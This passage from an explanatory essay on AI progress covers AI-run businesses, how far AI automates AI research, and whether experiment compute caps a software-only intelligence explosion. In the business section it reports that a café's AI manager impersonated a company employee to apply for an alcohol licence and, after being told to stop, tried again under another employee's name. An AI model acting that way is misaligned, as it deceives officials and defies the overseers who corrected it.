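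### AI in charge of a business

Running a business is a harder test of agency, since nobody specifies the tasks in advance. In the simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can. Wiblin reported that the best models' final balances had risen over a year from about $1,000 to about $10,000. The test's makers think a good human player could make over $60,000.

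The company Andon Labs put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and ordered food and coffee on most days. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application, bought 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence. After someone caught it and told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new cafés run by people also fail, so the losses alone are weak evidence about AI.

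The kinds of mistakes are more informative. The shop's AI manager, Luna, handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term strategic planning. Erdil's rule suggests the opposite, since strategy is a recent skill and people differ enormously in it. But he also warned that data would be particularly scarce in management, and that warning has held up better than the rule. A strategy's effects take months to appear, and even then it's hard to know whether another would have worked better, so a model gets very little feedback.

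Wiblin considered the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work one of the biggest uncertainties in forecasting AI. Models were improving at both, but he knew of no test that could tell whether the gap was shrinking, because the two kinds of work have no common scale. Redwood Research thought that AI's judgement in fields where work is harder to check was improving substantially more slowly than its general agentic ability. If so, fast progress on software and well-defined projects could continue for years while AI remained unable to do whole jobs. This would support Erdil's case for a long timeline even if evolution did little to explain the gap.

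### Flights, Pokémon and unfamiliar games

Erdil forecast that AI would be able to book a flight by the end of 2025. Patel thought this was more significant than Erdil did, arguing that other computer work consists of similar steps. Erdil said this was like reducing everything people do in the world to moving parts of their bodies, when the difficulty lies in putting the steps together.

Whether the forecast came true on time depends on how reliable the booking has to be, since people had little trust in agents for most of 2025. By mid-2026, Mona was doing errands at least as complicated as booking a flight, though it sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food. Erdil was therefore roughly right about the task, and also right that it would prove little, because an AI that could find an electricity supplier still couldn't run a profitable café.

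His Pokémon example became outdated sooner. In May 2025, about two weeks after the interview came out, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly the same game as Pokémon Red. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, an independent developer's software gave the model information from the game's memory and helped it navigate. Erdil had told Barnett that much better play on existing Pokémon games might change his mind, but that he would be more impressed if AI could play games for which it had never seen a guide.

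Besiroglu proposed a stricter version of that test to Patel, in which an AI would download an arbitrary game from Steam, an online shop for computer games, and play it to the end. To rule out narrow training, the game would have to be new enough that the model had seen no tutorials, discussions or earlier versions of it. AI had learned to win the strategy game StarCraft years before, but Erdil didn't count this as general agency because the system had learned to act in only one environment.

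The closest published test is probably ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was claiming a score of 99.9% for the company's new model.

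That is the company's own figure, and such scores depend partly on the software around the model, as they do for the freelance projects. But even a much lower score would be a huge improvement in six months, and the kind of progress that Erdil said in 2025 he wasn't seeing.

A commercial game is harder in other ways. It may last for dozens of hours and require quick reactions, an understanding of detailed moving scenes, and decisions whose consequences appear much later. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety still listed playtesting a real-time game among the jobs that AI couldn't do. But most commercial games explain their controls and borrow ideas from older games, which ARC-AGI-3 deliberately avoids. A model that knows a great deal about other games would therefore have some help with Besiroglu's test, but it would have to apply that knowledge for days, which Claude failed to do in Mount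 Moon.

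## Whether AI research is easier to automate than other remote work

Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will automate many routine jobs before it automates a researcher's. Their prediction depends on the argument, made in their essay for Epoch AI, that although research looks like the kind of abstract reasoning AI is already good at, most of the job consists of other things.

### What researchers do

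Erdil and Barnett's main evidence was a list of tasks from O\*NET, an American database of occupations. The list gives 14 tasks for medical scientists and scores each one for importance. Erdil and Barnett judged which of them AI could do by abstract reasoning alone, using language, logic and mathematics. Writing an article counts, for example, but preparing a tissue sample doesn't. Six of the 14 tasks qualified, including only one of the five most important, standardising drug dosages and manufacturing procedures.

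They then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that someone has to do in person. They concluded that much of research involves physical work or advanced agency.

The result for the top five tasks is less striking than it sounds. The six tasks that passed make up 40% of the total importance score, barely less than their 43% share of the list. Some of the labels are also debatable. Advising doctors passed, but planning a study and investigating the cause of a disease failed, even though a scientist can do much of that work at a desk. GPT-4.5 sorted the tasks into the paper's own categories, so its labels are hardly an independent check.

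Medical scientists are also a poor stand-in for AI researchers, who don't handle toxic materials, prepare organ samples or use electron microscopes. Without those three tasks, a majority of the remaining tasks pass (six of 11).

A bigger problem is that Erdil and Barnett didn't apply the same test to ordinary jobs. They suggested that AI might replace retail workers, estate agents and IT professionals before scientists. But estate agents have to show people round houses and shop assistants have to fill shelves, so the test might give the same result for those jobs. The lists show that research takes more than abstract reasoning, but they don't show that it takes more than other work does.

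The first task O\*NET lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI laboratory into more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run for faults. The tasks fall into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

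### Tasks and whole jobs

The prediction that whole research jobs will be automated late seems to conflict with the list Erdil published in December 2024, which put software engineering and parts of AI research among the tasks to be automated early.

For research, the two forecasts are compatible. The December list covered tasks that AI would automate "partially or fully", and it named only some parts of a researcher's job. AI can fully replace a researcher only when it can do the hardest part of the job, so it could start automating research early and still finish late.

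Software engineering is harder to reconcile because Erdil listed whole "roles", and much of the work at an AI laboratory is engineering. If AI took over those roles early, the laboratory would have something close to the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*, and the dispute would be about how much the rest of a researcher's job matters.

Partial automation can matter a great deal before any job disappears. Suppose AI takes over a share p of a project's work and does it s times as fast as a person, while people do the rest at their old speed. If the steps must be done in sequence, the project goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast, a result known in computing as Amdahl's law.

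| Share of work AI does | Speed-up if AI is five times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 4.2 times | 20 times |
| 100% | 5 times | no limit |

Erdil and Barnett pointed out that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment had already automated significant parts of research without causing an explosion of progress. But if those tools automated a fifth of the work, the table suggests that nobody should have expected one. At 80% automation, the speed-up would be obvious even though every researcher would still have a job. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility of AI research accelerating substantially before it is fully automated.

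The last column also shows why full automation is still a special case. As long as people do a fixed share of the work, the speed-up has a ceiling, however good AI gets at the rest. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, likewise predicts diminishing returns to AI agents until a model can do the whole research cycle without people. The table also leaves out the time and chips that experiments need, and including them could lower every figure.

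### What the laboratories report about themselves

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude. It says this probably understates the share, because its tracing has gaps and some of the other lines are generated automatically rather than written by people. The figure doesn't measure who decided what the code should do.

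The typical Anthropic engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated that the increase still implies coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

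Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had already found that a staff survey in the earlier risk report was too small and poorly framed to show much about the level of risk.

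Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than coding. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's list of tasks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported the index's results for August 2026.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | Nothing, or assists while a person mostly drives | under 10% |
| 3, collaborates | Large pieces of a task under close direction | 64–74% |
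| 4, leads | Most of a task from a high-level request, with a person supervising and correcting | 26% |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task with little or no human involvement | none |

The share at level 4 had been under 1% in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March.) The rise was very fast, but the boundary between levels 3 and 4 is partly a matter of opinion, and Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". If a lot of work was just below the boundary in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved much of it into level 4.

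OpenAI uses a different milestone, the "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company had reached this milestone by September. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Three hours spent on a dead end add as much to the total as three hours that produce something useful.

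OpenAI also found that, over six months, a person had to step in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an unclear result. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The intern can therefore meet OpenAI's definition without being able to choose a research question.

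Both companies chose what to measure and publish, and outsiders can't check most of it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warned that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### Research with and without a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the performance the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed all of their experiments themselves and closed 97%.

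The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. They worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, while two people each working a 40-hour week would have put in 80. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could always measure their progress.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to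 rented chips. The original authors then reviewed each resulting paper as they would any conference submission.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty rented machines, though most of the researchers' collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small datasets that they had often made up themselves. They then spent days refining weak negative results, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

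Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, though, because the AI reviewer made many of the same criticisms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with it.

The result may already be out of date. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about five times as high in November 2026 as Opus 4.8 had in July. Nobody has published results on the same research test for a model that strong.

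Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

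Claude's 64% win rate comes from moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won about 20% of the time. At these rates, Claude would beat the researchers overall only if they chose badly about two-thirds of the time. The test does show that the models' judgement is improving, and Claude could already be useful for catching mistakes.

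Anthropic suggests that judgement may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, agents that do well on tasks with a measurable score could automate most of that progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a known measure. The answer affects how much weight their result deserves.

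### How far ahead AI research is

AI has automated coding further than most other remote work. Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, while in July the best AI completed only 15.8% of the Center for AI Safety's freelance test projects to a professional standard. If the odds of success on those projects keep rising as fast as they have since October 2025, the score will reach 80% around June 2027, about a year after code did. The real lead is probably shorter, because Anthropic's engineers direct and review Claude's code, while the AI does the freelance projects without help.

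AI research as a whole is not obviously easier to automate than other remote work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, and the best score on the freelance projects passed 26% between July and November. The two measures differ in difficulty, since a person can correct Claude's work at level 4, which makes the research measure easier, but a freelance project comes with a clearer brief than many research tasks do. Even so, the comparison is not evidence that AI research is years ahead.

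Some routine jobs may be closer to full automation than research is. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic weighted the tasks in each occupation by their importance and by how often Claude succeeded at them. Claude could do large parts of a data entry worker's job, which fits Erdil and Barnett's prediction, but it could also do large parts of a database architect's job, which is skilled technical work.

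The laboratories' lead also partly reflects who uses the tools. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that only 20% had adopted coding agents, although 81% had tried chatbots in their research. By August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. Social scientists could probably automate more of their work with existing tools.

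AI is still bad at choosing good research questions, noticing dead ends and deciding when a result is good enough. It has similar trouble running a shop, which supports Erdil and Barnett's view that a researcher's whole job is about as hard to automate as other office jobs. But AI laboratories may find it easier to teach AI these skills for research than for business, because they have detailed records of their own researchers' decisions and can often find out within days instead of months whether an experiment worked. If that feedback is enough to teach good judgement, automation could quickly advance further in AI research than in other remote work.

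## Whether experiment compute limits software progress

An AI system that could do everything a researcher does would still need chips to test its ideas, since nobody can work out from theory alone whether a new training method will produce a better model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs and the other 90% into experiments. If a laboratory replaced a thousand human researchers with a million AI researchers and kept the same chips, each would have at most a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

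### Research with two inputs

The basic model of the software loop has one input, research effort. Erdil and Barnett think a realistic model needs two, the thinking that researchers do and the experiments they run. Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = [w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is total research input, C is experiment compute and L is the work of researchers, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 at the start. The weight w is the importance of compute at that point, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and R can grow without limit while C stays fixed. If σ is below 1, R has a ceiling. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes C^w × L^(1−w), which has no ceiling but grows more slowly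 than L.)

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett said they knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research. For illustration, they used 0.7, Oberfield and Raval's estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. This makes ρ about −0.43. As L grows, its term in the formula shrinks towards zero, and R approaches w^(−2.33). That is about 5 if the two inputs have equal weights, and about 17 if compute has a weight of 30%.

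| Researchers' work, with compute fixed | σ = 0.7, equal weights | σ = 0.7, 30% on compute | σ = 0.83, equal weights | σ = 1, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 13 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 17 | 32 | no limit |

The ceiling depends heavily on the weight given to compute. If a laboratory minimizes its costs, each input's weight equals its share of research spending, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Giving compute the other two-thirds lowers the ceiling to 2.6. But a laboratory with too few people to make good use of its chips would have a much lower weight on compute, and so a higher ceiling.

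### A ceiling on speed

Erdil and Barnett wrote that an elasticity of 0.7 would make any software-only singularity end before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson said he wasn't sure where this claim came from. His best guess was that it came from a limit on research speed of about six times today's, which he calculated by rounding ρ to −0.4.

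The ceiling slows research but doesn't cap the total improvement. Suppose software efficiency starts out doubling every six months, even unlimited AI researchers then raise research input only fivefold, and doubling research input doubles the rate of progress. Software becomes ten times as efficient after about six months if r, the returns to research effort, is 3, about 15 months if r is 1, and a little over two and a half years if r is 0.7. Progress slows as ideas become harder to find, but it doesn't stop at tenfold in any of these cases.

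The claim makes more sense if "fizzle out" means that progress stops accelerating. With equal weights, 1% more work from researchers raises research input by only 0.5% at first, and by less as researchers become more plentiful relative to chips. Progress accelerates only while this percentage multiplied by r is above 1, so r must be above 2 for acceleration to begin. If r is 3, acceleration ends once software is five times as efficient, and progress peaks at 14% faster than at the start. Acceleration ends before a tenfold improvement for any r below about 3.7, or below about 2.15 if compute has a weight of 30%. Forethought's adjusted range for r was 0.5 to 2. If σ is 0.7 and experiments need a fixed amount of compute, Erdil and Barnett are right that the loop would soon stop accelerating.

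Automating AI research could still be very disruptive even if experiment compute limits progress. When AI first takes over research, the amount of research labor may jump a thousandfold. If labor and compute have equal weights, research would immediately run 4.5 times as fast, though it could hardly accelerate any further.

### Do chips explain past progress?

The manufacturing figure was an example, and the argument also relies on the history of AI. Besiroglu told Patel that traditional software had improved by roughly 30% a year, about as fast as computer hardware. In the deep-learning era, AI software progress and compute growth both sped up. By early 2025, Erdil and Barnett put both rates at three to four times a year.

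Patel objected that the match in growth rates between experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency doesn't show that one caused the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses estimates in which algorithmic efficiency, experiment compute and staff all roughly triple each year. The match therefore supports the theory that researchers produce the progress as much as the theory that chips do. All three could also be growing because investors have put more money into AI.

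Besiroglu also pointed out that new algorithms tend to come from laboratories with many chips, not from universities. This fits the bottleneck theory, but well-funded laboratories can presumably also hire better researchers. Patel gave the counterexample of OpenAI, which overtook Google DeepMind despite having much less compute. Erdil replied that if both inputs are necessary, either can be the bottleneck, and a badly run laboratory will waste its chips. He compared this to an army, where excellent leadership won't get very far with only 100 soldiers. The reply is correct, but it means that comparisons between laboratories provide little evidence about σ unless they account for staff quality.

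Besiroglu's last argument was that many of the biggest recent advances were ways of using hardware better. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, lets chips do more of the work in parallel, and flash attention carries out one of the transformer's main calculations more efficiently. These examples show that researchers care a lot about compute, but not how much compute they needed to make the discoveries. Automated researchers would also be trying to get more out of the same chips.

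Erdil admitted that his arguments against a software-only singularity were "not very strong". He relied on a general expectation that important inputs are hard to replace, which is a reasonable starting point, but AI research may differ from manufacturing in relevant ways.

### Smaller and cheaper experiments

The strongest reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many tests on models of a given ability. Both inputs in the formula then double together, so σ no longer matters, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in the model with effort alone.

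A sceptic can answer that researchers learn little about current models from tests on older ones, so progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training run. When software improves, a laboratory also trains a more capable model, and a test at the new frontier uses as large a share of the laboratory's chips as before.

Davidson thinks this answer proves too much. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen sharply. If the number of these experiments were a serious bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck theory, in which fewer near-frontier experiments must slow progress however many researchers there are. It is weaker evidence against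 milder versions, because laboratories were hiring many more researchers over the same period.

The truth may be in between. Each doubling of efficiency might increase the number of useful experiments by only about 40%, because researchers have to make some of them larger. In that case, if σ is below 1, experiments eventually become the limiting input, and r must exceed 2 instead of 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Some estimates of r for other kinds of software exceed 2, but most don't.

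Researchers can also save compute by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early, and predicting how a large model will behave from a small one. If tests at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu (2025) pointed out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that a one-off saving like this only raises the starting level and doesn't remove the ceiling. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

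Forethought gives several more reasons to distrust elasticities from other industries:

- The data usually cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas the software loop would change the ratio by several orders of magnitude.
- The estimates measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster.
- Firms find it easier to replace one input with another over longer periods, because they can reorganise production. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.
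- AI may have several routes to improvement, and a laboratory could pick the one that depends least on compute.

Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

He had heard that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to an elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87 and, with equal weights, a ceiling between about 2 and 100. He found a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubted even one below 30, so he settled on an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. His reasoning depends on what he and the researchers he talked to thought they could do with an unlimited supply of excellent colleagues. Their experience is relevant, but nobody has ever had such a supply.

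Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without new hardware, at 10 to 40%, even allowing for compute bottlenecks. That takes about 17 doublings in a year, compared with two at the starting pace used above, so the ceiling of five would rule it out. Davidson and Houlden used a less extreme measure, estimating a chance of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten.

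Data could also be a bottleneck, since a laboratory can't get all the data it needs by running more chips. Forethought answers that software progress already means achieving the same result with less compute and less data, so the loop can continue without a growing supply of data. This answer holds if the progress comes from better learning algorithms. If it has come mainly from better training data, as one researcher cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues, future progress depends on whether AI can produce that data itself. Filtering text from the internet may be a one-time gain, but AI systems could help design new training tasks.

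### One thirtieth of the compute

As evidence that researchers can manage with fewer chips, Patel told Besiroglu and Erdil about a survey in which Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how they would do with a thirtieth of their compute. Patel said they expected to make a third of their normal progress. In summing up, however, he said that a tenth of the compute would reduce progress by a third, which would leave researchers with two-thirds of it. He didn't say how many people had answered or where Kokotajlo had published the results, so the figure is hearsay in either version.

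The number 30 comes from the assumption that AI researchers will think 30 times as fast as people. With the same chips, each would have a thirtieth as much compute as a person per hour of thinking. If it made a third as much progress as a person per hour of thinking, it would make ten times as much per real hour. In the second version, a researcher thinking ten times as fast as a person would make a little under seven times as much progress per real hour.

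Even the first version doesn't show whether research speed has a ceiling. The formula gives a third of the progress on a thirtieth of the compute if σ is 1 and compute has a weight of 32%, in which case extra researchers can speed up progress without limit. It gives the same result if σ is 0.7 and compute has a weight of 18%, but then research can never go more than about 53 times as fast. The survey, if accurate, does count against the lowest ceilings, because with σ at 0.7 and equal weights, researchers should expect only a tenth of their normal progress.

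Erdil objected that an individual can't easily judge what would happen to a whole industry. A researcher who lost most of their chips would still benefit from discoveries by people who had kept theirs. But if every laboratory had a thirtieth of its compute, there would be fewer discoveries to borrow.

### An estimate from company data

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure σ for AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' use of compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages leads a company to use 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

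When all research compute is counted, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (σ) is 2.58, meaning researchers can easily replace chips. When near-frontier experiments are counted instead, the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell over the decade, while the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

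The answer depends almost entirely on what counts as an experiment, and neither estimate is reliable. The data contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most of them, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warned that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio had changed a lot.

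The first estimate is also less reliable than it looks. As a check, Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently and got 0.89. They described this as similar to the main result, but the main result is above 1 and this one is below it, where the ceiling appears. Since 0.89 is only about one standard error below 1, it can't settle which side σ is on either. A more basic problem is that AI companies probably would have bought far more compute even if its price hadn't changed, because investors were giving them far more money. The calculation could count these purchases as a response to lower prices, which would make σ look too high.

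If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but progress accelerates only if r multiplied by researchers' weight is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts compute's weight at about two-thirds, which leaves one-third for researchers, so r would have to exceed 3. Anyone who expects a software-only singularity should therefore explain why σ is at least 1, and either why researchers' weight is large enough or why better software will keep reducing the compute that experiments need.

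The theoretical paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI thinking can replace human thinking in research. It leaves out experiment compute but notes that a lack of it could still prevent an explosion.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Erdil also made an argument that doesn't depend on σ. He thought most important software innovations work only at large scale, so software might improve much more slowly if compute stopped growing.

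Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In 2024, Anson Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and others had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other studies' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested multiplied this by less than ten, so the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

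Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of language model, at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly low standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, even without further improvements to it. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data.

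Past growth in compute produced some of what looked like software progress. If a developer adopts the transformer once and then only trains larger models, its measured efficiency relative to an LSTM rises every year. Counting this rise as a result of new research makes the returns to research look higher than they are.

The experiments used small transformers, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. But their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and they tested neither better training data nor reinforcement learning.

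Even if the gains from new algorithms depend on scale, a laboratory with fixed compute could still make progress. If someone had invented the transformer only in 2023, developers would have received the whole gain at once, because their chips were already powerful enough. Today's laboratories have even more compute, and there may be undiscovered algorithms that would work very well at their present scale. With fixed compute, though, the advantage of each discovery would stop growing, and researchers couldn't find out which ideas work only on much larger models.

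*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how extreme this limit could be with a simple model in which training compute caps the gains from better algorithms. At the cap, even perfect algorithms would add nothing until someone built more chips. But the paper also offers a more optimistic explanation for the results of Gundlach and colleagues. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to growing compute because they were looking for them. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for different ones.

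Forecasters on the research-first side have moved slightly in Erdil's direction. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its model so that a laboratory has to do a training run before it can benefit from better software. This change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Is AI research speeding itself up yet?

Another approach is to measure the whole feedback loop without separating thought from experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how much more productive AI research becomes when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. In its calibration, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

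The actual productivity gain seems to be lower than 15% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain and possibly zero. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

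Even 9% per point is probably too high, because researchers' work is only one input to research. If σ is 1 and their work accounts for a third of research input, making them four times as productive raises total input by about 60%, or 3% per point.

The 15% threshold could also be too high. It assumes algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At tenfold a year, the highest estimate the paper lists, the threshold falls to about 7% if nothing else in the calculation changes. The feedback is probably getting stronger too, since each new model tends to help researchers more than the last. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that AI progress wasn't sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026, but it isn't evidence that this won't start soon.

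Other estimates of how much AI helps vary widely. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo's median estimate was a twofold speed-up in coding at AI companies, though coding is only part of research. He treated 1.04 times, from a METR study of programmers, as roughly the lowest plausible value. He expected the speed-up multiplier minus 1 to double every five months, which would take the multiplier from 2 to 20 in a little under two years.

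METR has also tested what happens when agents can spend more money on the problem of training a small language model faster. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' spending covered experiments as well as thinking, so they seem to have stalled because they ran out of good ideas, not because they lacked compute. This was a single run on one problem, but it suggests that compute may not yet be what limits automated research, and that it could become more of a bottleneck as agents improve.

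Laboratories already have to choose between using their chips for experiments and using them to run coding models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. It presumably expects more from those models than from some of the experiments it could have run instead.

### An experiment that could settle it

Besiroglu told Patel that some laboratories have several teams working on training methods, with different numbers of people and different amounts of compute. He wanted to see their results but didn't expect them to change his mind much, because no sensible company would give a team a hundred times more researchers than its compute can support.

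The formula shows why this matters. Here is how much research input would rise with compute fixed and equal weights at the start:

| Researchers' work | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubled | 1.38 times | 1.41 times | 1.47 times |
| 100 times as much | 3.7 times | 10 times | 35 times |

Doubling a team gives almost the same result whatever the value of σ, and ordinary variation between projects would hide the small difference. The theories' predictions would differ clearly if the team grew a hundredfold.

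*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute, and suggests using AI agents as a cheaper replacement for human staff. With agents, a laboratory could also make the teams very unbalanced, giving some a hundred times as many agents as others but the same experiment compute, and giving others more compute but no more agents. The paper's cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could help establish the weights, but would reveal little about σ because the changes are too small.

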